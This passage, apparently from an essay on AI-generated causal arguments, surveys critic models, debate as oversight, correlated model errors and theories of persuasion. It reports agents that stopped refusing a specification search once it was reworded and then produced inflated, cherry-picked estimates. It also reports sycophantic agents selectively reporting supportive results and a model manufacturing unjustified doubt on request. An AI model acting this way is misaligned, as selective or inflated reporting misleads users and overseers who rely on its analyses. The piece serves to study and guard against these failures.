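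The agents stopped refusing when the prompt described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. They then worked systematically through many specifications and produced inflated estimates. The estimates were more inflated in studies whose design left more choices open.

This is awkward for the proposed check, in which an AI is also asked to try several sets of assumptions to show uncertainty. An honest report gives the result under every diagram instead of presenting the most favourable result as the answer, which would be p-hacking. A check that lets the AI run many diagrams without ensuring that it reports them all could therefore make cherry-picking easier.

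An agent that can choose which results to report may not need to search for a favorable analysis. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), an article for Codex users, describes an experiment in which wording a request to invite confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The statistical analysis stayed the same, but the agent selected different results to report. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), from the same website, attributes the experiment to Alizadeh and colleagues and says each agent ran 20 times, so the percentages may rest on rather few analyses. If they hold up, requiring agents to report every result would help more here than a better set of diagrams.

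Balani and Panda tested how a language model describes existing statistical results. They showed it short summaries of results and asked for a reading that was balanced, honest, brutally critical or as persuasively positive as possible. Another model compared each of the 480 responses with the correct interpretation.

When the summary described a real and consistent effect, the model cast unjustified doubt on it in 29 of 30 responses under the critical instruction and in none under the balanced one. It cited concerns such as the sample size or effects that looked suspiciously uniform, and didn't invent any numbers. An AI could use similar arguments to make a sound scientific consensus look shaky.

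When the summary described an effect that disappeared after adjustment for the length of the responses in the study, none of the model's 120 answers misinterpreted it, whatever the instruction. But the summary stated that the effect had failed this test, so the model only had to repeat it. An AI arguing from a convenient causal diagram would have no such statement to repeat.

The study in the summary compared two ways of prompting a model, and response length, the supposed confounder, comes after the prompt. Length could therefore be a mediator instead, the same problem as in the exercise example. Balani and Panda scored the answers as if only one diagram were possible.

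### Arguments without a dataset

Most people who ask an AI about causes don't give it any data, and they get a few paragraphs of prose in reply. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted multiverse analysis to such answers. Their system breaks an open-ended question into a series of decisions and writes a different answer for each path through them. For "Should we fear death?", the first decision might be whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. The reader picks an option, continues to an answer, and can then go back to see where the other option leads.

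The system generates the decisions, checks them and repairs any that fail. For example, it checks whether the options are really distinct and whether an important one is missing. An expert in each field helped the researchers adjust the system to that field's standards.

An AI could handle a causal question the same way. If someone asks whether exercise improves mood, it could first ask whether people sleep better because they exercise or exercise more because they sleep well, and then show the conclusion that follows from each answer. A reader who knows nothing about statistics could follow this more easily than a table of adjustment sets.

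But arguments in prose lack a safeguard that data analyses have. Once an analyst has a dataset and a diagram, the rules for choosing controls restrict which estimates they can report, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In a prose argument, the AI writes both the assumption and the conclusion that supposedly follows from it. Ye and colleagues note that language models often misrepresent a viewpoint when told to adopt it, and tend to give similar answers whichever view they are told to take. The models' written reasoning also often fails to match the process that produced the answer. So an AI could describe three rival diagrams in words and draw a conclusion from each that the diagram doesn't support.

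There is still little evidence that such a system helps readers. Ye and colleagues tested theirs with 15 people, who worked on philosophy essays, guidelines for how an AI should answer controversial requests, or poetry. Participants said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. None of these tasks involved estimating a causal effect, and the system was not arguing for a particular side.

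None of these experiments trained a model to persuade and then let it choose its own diagram. Bertran and colleagues came closest, but they steered their agents with instructions instead of training, fixed the estimand in advance and didn't ask for a diagram. Researchers could test this directly with the survey of 595 workers by assigning a model trained to persuade to argue either that unions raise pay a lot or that they raise it only a little, then comparing how often it assumes that occupation came before union coverage in each case. An honest analyst would make that assumption equally often whichever side it was assigned.

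## Does a second model that proposes competing diagrams help?

An AI arguing for a large union pay premium can help its case by assuming that people's occupations came before their union coverage. One way to counter this is to have a second model challenge the conclusion. The first model, the *arguer*, states its conclusion, supporting diagram and estimate. The second, the *critic*, must then produce a defensible diagram under which the conclusion fails, and the reader sees both.

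### The arrangement applied to union pay

Suppose the arguer claims that a union contract raises pay by at least 10%. Under Okubo's rules, each disputed arrow needs a published mechanism or an argument that the analyst labels as hypothetical. Missing arrows need a reason too, since each model leaves out the arrow that the other draws:

| | Arguer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed arrow | Occupation → union coverage | Union coverage → occupation |
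| Evidence for it | Job histories showing that people entered their occupations before a contract covered them | Job histories showing that contracts led people to enter or stay in certain occupations |
| Reason for leaving out the other arrow | Workers rarely change occupation because of a contract | Earlier occupation makes no difference to who gets covered |
| Effect on pay | About 11% | About 7% |

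Neither model can cite the fact that union contracts covered far more blue-collar than white-collar workers, because both diagrams predict it.

The critic would find its missing arrow hard to defend, since people's jobs surely affect whether they ever meet a union. A better reply would keep the arguer's arrow and add another, so that earlier occupation affects coverage and coverage affects later occupation. The 1982 survey gives no estimate under that diagram, so the data would no longer support the arguer's claim, though they wouldn't contradict it.

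The wording of the claim also matters. If the arguer says only that unions raise pay, all six diagrams that give an estimate support the claim, and rearranging the same arrows won't help the critic. The critic would have to add something new, such as an unmeasured difference in skill, and could cite Cornwell and Rupert's much lower estimate from following the same workers over time. A critic that considered only the familiar dispute would report no objection and wrongly reassure the reader.

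### Separate agents and ten published papers

Gao and Xiao built the nearest working system after their 150-agent experiment, in which agents that saw one another's reports tended to copy them. Their system assesses a published study using its data and code, and no agent checks its own work:

- One agent reproduces the published estimates.
- Another lists the choices a competent researcher would face, including options it suspects are wrong.
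- A separate agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid, and picks the significance test before any estimates exist.
- A coding agent runs the chosen specifications.
- A reviewing agent looks for errors in the code and can send it back.

Other agents compare the results with what the authors wrote and draft a report. Gao and Xiao tried the system on ten studies from a management journal, which cost $28 to $96 per study. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Combining the most important ones gave 1,755 estimates.

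In this table, an estimate supports the published conclusion if it has the same sign and is statistically significant under the test the agents picked:

| Paper | Same sign | Supports the conclusion | Main problem the agents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Controls measured after treatment |
| B | 72% | 9% | Standard errors ignored how treatment was assigned |
| C | 95% | 3% | Same as B |
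| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | None that overturned the result |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | Sample selected after treatment |
| E | 22% | 0% | Comparison group included units already treated |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% | None that overturned the result |
| F, secondary analysis | 68% | 20% | Sensitive to the form of the treatment variable |
| G | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and few treated groups |
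| H | 77% | 0% | Failed a test based on the actual random assignment |
| I | 64% | 10% | Groups were already on different trends |
| J | 93% | 47% | An apparent effect before treatment began |

The direction of the published effect usually held up better than its statistical significance. The percentages can mislead, though, because in Paper J, 90 of the 91 supporting estimates failed the check for an effect before treatment. Five of the ten papers explicitly stated that a result or check was sound, but their own data contradicted the claim.

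The agents' ruling on Paper D depended on a causal assumption. The paper's interpretation relied partly on a subsample defined by a choice that came after the policy change under study. If the policy affects that choice, the people who make it with the policy in place may differ from those who make it without, which would make comparing them misleading. The subsample also excluded nearly all the treated observations from after the change. The validating agent therefore ruled out the subsample for the main analysis.

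Paper A had a similar problem with its controls. It measured several of them after treatment, and two changed abruptly when treatment began. When the agents left the controls out, all 216 estimates were still positive, but the typical estimate was half the published size.

So the system can detect some causal mistakes, but it varies analytic choices, not whole diagrams. If it assessed the union study, the validating agent would have to give adjustment for occupation a single rating. Rating it valid or invalid would hide one of the two answers, and rating it questionable could put both in the same set of results without showing which assumption each depends on. To compare diagrams, Gao and Xiao could have one agent list diagrams instead of choices and another check the evidence for each arrow.

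The reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones. One coding agent, for example, had described an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomization test, which would have produced plausible but wrong numbers. But Gao and Xiao don't know how often the system raises false alarms, because they didn't test it on studies whose correct answers were known. The agents also weren't arguing for a side, so the results don't show how well the division of labour works when one of them is.

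### Can language models draw causal diagrams?

A critic has to propose sensible arrows, and language models look much better at this when they have memorized the answer. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 the name of a well-known textbook diagram and its variables, but none of its arrows. GPT-4 filled in every arrow correctly for three small diagrams, almost certainly because they were in its training data.

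They then tested models on four diagrams that experts had published after the models' training data ended. They scored each answer with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with every wrong or missing arrow. One method scored 0.93 on an eight-variable textbook diagram, but 0.54 on a new 11-variable diagram about Alzheimer's disease and 0.05 on a 63-variable diagram of Covid-19 complications.

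On a smaller Covid-19 diagram, about the lungs, the model's mistakes were mostly missing arrows. Its precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.45, so it proposed about ten arrows, nine of them correct, and missed 11 of the diagram's 20. A layperson who checked only the proposed arrows would have been impressed, but leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption too.

When Srivastava and colleagues used the model's diagram as a starting point for tests of independence in data, the score for the lung diagram rose from 0.60 to 0.71. But they had simulated some of the data from the experts' diagrams, and real data would fit those diagrams less neatly.

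These models are several generations old, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, but still with a five-step process rather than a single prompt. The model drew diagrams for individual hospital patients, with 14 variables and 21 arrows on average. The researchers built a tool that showed each diagram next to the model's reasoning and the patient's record so that people could check it.

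A better test of a critic than agreement with experts would be whether it can find the diagrams that informed people disagree about, including those the arguer left out. Five experts contributed to the Alzheimer's diagram, and they disagreed so much that it includes only the arrows that at least two of them supported. An arrow counted as an error against this diagram could therefore be one that an expert would defend.

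For an old dispute like the one over unions, the critic may only need to reproduce rival positions that economists have already written down. Its task would be harder for a new claim about variables that nobody has studied together, and readers would also have fewer places to look for help.

A second model can also fall short by refining the first model's diagram instead of proposing a rival. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025), which used GPT-4o and Claude, one model drew a diagram and another checked it for inconsistencies and possible confounders. This may improve the diagram, but the reader gets only one agreed answer. If the models had done this with the union data, the reader might never have learned of the choice between 11% and 7%.

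### Would both models miss the same thing?

Two models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

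*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a critic. Suppose the arguer overlooks an important diagram in 30% of cases, and the critic is equally forgetful. If they forget independently, both overlook it in 9% of cases. If the critic also overlooks 80% of the diagrams that the arguer overlooks, that figure rises to 24%. (These percentages are invented, since neither study measured how often models overlook a diagram.)

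Gao and Xiao's work gives more direct evidence that a different model can still help. They reran the whole assessment of the ten papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and compared its ratings with those of the original Claude agents. The ratings agreed on 66% of the options that could be matched, and the overall verdicts agreed for six of the ten papers. Agreement was higher on estimation methods (74%) than on what to measure, whom to include and what to control for (60%). The second group includes most of the choices that depend on a causal diagram.

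For Paper I, the OpenAI model never proposed controlling for the different trends the groups were already on. Of its estimates, 46% supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the original assessment. In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an option always made the paper look better. They recommend combining suggestions from several models.

But a critic that shares an arguer's mistake could accept the mistaken diagram. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company.

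Shared blind spots matter less if the arguer is cherry-picking on purpose, because it has already identified the damaging diagram it leaves out. Even another copy of the same model might then be a useful critic, as long as it has the opposite task and hasn't read the arguer's case first. A different model is more valuable for catching honest oversights.

### Do debates between models lead to better answers?

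A second model can help by acting as a critic when the first misuses a diagram. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025), one language model answered a yes-or-no question about cause and effect, and another checked its reasoning for flaws. If they disagreed, they could exchange up to two more messages. The study used 10,112 questions with known answers.

In one question, talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66 among students at elite institutions. One model concluded that talent affects how hard students work. The other pointed out that talent and hard work both help students get admitted, so admission is a collider, and looking only at admitted students creates the correlation. The first model then changed its answer.

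Debate raised one model's accuracy from 78% to 87% and the other's from 84% to 89%. But every question stated the causal structure, so neither model had to propose a diagram or defend a doubtful arrow. Both models could also change their answers. Vamosi and Forkert chose this format partly because earlier research suggested that making models defend an assigned position can worsen their answers, and the arguer and the critic would both have assigned positions.

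Other experiments have used a judge who knows less than the debaters, which is closer to a layperson's situation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge couldn't see. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Language model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

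The debaters could quote from the text, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, but a dispute about an arrow may have no text that contains the answer. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked. On other tasks, results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. Judges did consistently better with debate than when they heard from a single model that might have been assigned the wrong answer. This is encouraging because a reader without a critic hears only from the arguer.

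In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that people judged claims about Covid-19 more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after hearing from one system. Fact-checkers could settle these claims, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would help when two diagrams fit the same data.

### How the wrong side can win

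In *Using Models to Persuade*, the economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study persuaders who compete by offering different explanations of the same facts. They assume that people prefer whichever explanation makes the known facts look most probable. This preference can favour a story made up after the event.

A share price might rise for three days and then fall for three days purely by chance. If each day is like a coin toss, that sequence has a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. A persuader can claim instead that prices always move in three-day cycles. This false story gives the sequence a probability of 1, so it fits the past 64 times better than the truth.

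Competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily fix this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a claim after seeing the data is

P(claim | data) = P(claim) × P(data | claim) / P(data) ≤ P(claim) / P(data)

where the probabilities of the data come from the persuader's explanation. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a claim has a 20% chance of being true. An explanation that gives the data a probability of 0.5 can raise this to at most 40%. An explanation that makes the data certain leaves it at 20%. If persuaders compete by fitting the data more and more closely, readers can end up learning less and less from the data.

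In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) assume that people prefer the explanation that implies the best outcome for them. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, illustrate this with face masks. Suppose masks do reduce infections. If most people believe this and wear them, infections are low, and a rival story that masks do nothing becomes attractive because it implies that infections would stay low even if people stopped wearing them. If most people believe the rival story, infections are high, and the true story becomes attractive because it offers a way to reduce them, so both stories always keep some believers. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how well this theory describes real behaviour.

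Competition can also favour the side with the easier job. Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) show in *Causal Persuasion* that convincing someone of a causal effect is often much easier than convincing them there is none. In their example, an MBA has no effect on pay, but able people and people with good social skills are more likely to get one and also earn more.

A business school shows an employee true data in which job experience is unrelated to having an MBA among workers in general, but related to it among people with the same pay. If MBAs, pay and experience were the only variables that mattered, this pattern would mean that experience and MBAs both affect pay, which makes pay a collider. The employee concludes that an MBA raises pay.

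The employer now tries to correct the mistake by pointing out the role of ability. But people with MBAs still earn more than equally able people without them, because social skills also matter. To remove the whole association, the employer would have to identify every common cause.

The critic has an easier task than the employer because it doesn't have to show that an MBA is worthless. It only has to draw a defensible diagram in which something the school left out affects both who gets an MBA and how much people earn. The employee's conclusion then no longer follows from the data. But this leaves the employee uncertain rather than convinced of the truth. Similarly, if experts think a treatment has no effect and an AI claims it does, a critic can show that the AI hasn't proved its case without being able to show that the experts are right.

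Burkovskaya and Starkov also find a limit on deception. If readers accept a causal direction only when the data rule out every alternative built from the variables they have seen, a persuader can't convince them that the true direction is reversed. Readers who accept any diagram that fits the data are much easier to fool, because any correlation is enough to persuade them.

### How people choose between two causal explanations

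Ambuehl and Thysen tested whether ordinary people can reject a bad causal explanation. In each round, two advisers recommended different investments to participants. Each adviser described, in plain language and with a diagram, how four variables affected one another. Participants could open charts of the real data to check the advice, and they earned more if they followed the better recommendation.

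Three-fifths of them consistently rejected explanations that the data contradicted. They worked out what each diagram implied and found the right chart among 18 without being told how. They succeeded mainly by checking whether two variables were related, and didn't need to calculate how strongly.

Another fifth noticed contradictions in simple correlations but missed those that appeared only when a third variable was held fixed. The remaining fifth did not use the data consistently. Tripling the payments made no difference.

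This is encouraging for the case for showing readers two diagrams, but the participants had the advantage of ready-made charts, advisers who didn't try to charm them, and data they could use to identify many of the wrong explanations. A reader of the union survey could open every chart and still not know whether occupation came before coverage.

When participants couldn't check the explanations against data, about two-thirds chose cautiously, avoiding the worst possible outcome. The other third chose the explanation that promised the most, as Eliaz and Spiegler assume people do, but that share fell to a tenth when the researchers presented the payoffs differently. Caution may be a good way to make a decision. A worker unsure whether union membership is worth the dues might sensibly plan on a gain of 7%. But caution doesn't show which diagram is true, and an arguer could exploit it by making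 its own conclusion sound like the safe choice.

Readers may also compromise between the two diagrams. Ambuehl and Thysen mention an experiment by Kendall and Charles in which people who heard two conflicting explanations chose something in between. Like averaging the estimates, compromising can lead readers to an answer that neither diagram supports.

Adding arrows might also make a diagram more attractive. *Choosing Between Causal Interpretations* (2024), an earlier version of Ambuehl and Thysen's work based on a different experiment, found that more people preferred complex explanations than simple ones. Ambuehl and Thysen later redesigned the experiment to fix several weaknesses, so this result is tentative. Extra arrows also make a diagram harder to refute, so if the result holds, an arguer could benefit in both ways by adding them.

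### How to get a useful critic

A weak critic could be worse than none, because if it offers only an implausible diagram, readers will think the arguer has survived a serious challenge. Using another company's model as the critic should help and costs little. It would also help if the critic drew its diagram before seeing the arguer's, so that it couldn't copy it.

A critic that always has to object would produce a rival diagram even when the arguer is right, and readers might think the question is more open than it is. The critic should therefore be allowed to return no objection when it finds no defensible one. Any rival diagram it does propose should come with an account of what would have to be true for that diagram to hold. Fisher's hidden cause of smoking and lung cancer, for example, looks much less plausible once readers know how strong it would have to be.

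Whether the critic helps also depends on how developers reward it. A critic rewarded for changing readers' minds would learn to persuade, and rewarding every diagram that overturns the conclusion would encourage far-fetched ones. A better rule would reward a diagram only if it changes the conclusion and the arguer tries and fails to refute it with data, dates or published evidence.

In the job-training example, the critic would get no reward for proposing the diagram in which past earnings had no effect on who joined, because the arguer could point to data that contradict it. But data can't contradict a diagram with so many arrows that it implies nothing testable, so the critic should also have to give positive evidence for the disputed arrows in its diagram.

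No experiment described here has tested such a reward. Researchers could start with questions that good experiments have already answered, and count how often the critic exposes a false conclusion and how often it casts doubt on a true one. Gao and Xiao propose a similar benchmark for their system that includes sound findings, findings of no effect, and studies with deliberate flaws.

Human experts are the best protection when both models miss the same error or when the model defending the wrong diagram writes better. An expert's time is better spent on the one or two arrows that change the answer than on checking everything, since in Gao and Xiao's assessments the reviewing agents found the serious coding errors before any human did. For union pay, that means asking someone who knows the industry whether workers typically chose their occupation before a union contract covered them and, if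 that person has a stake in the answer, asking a second expert too.
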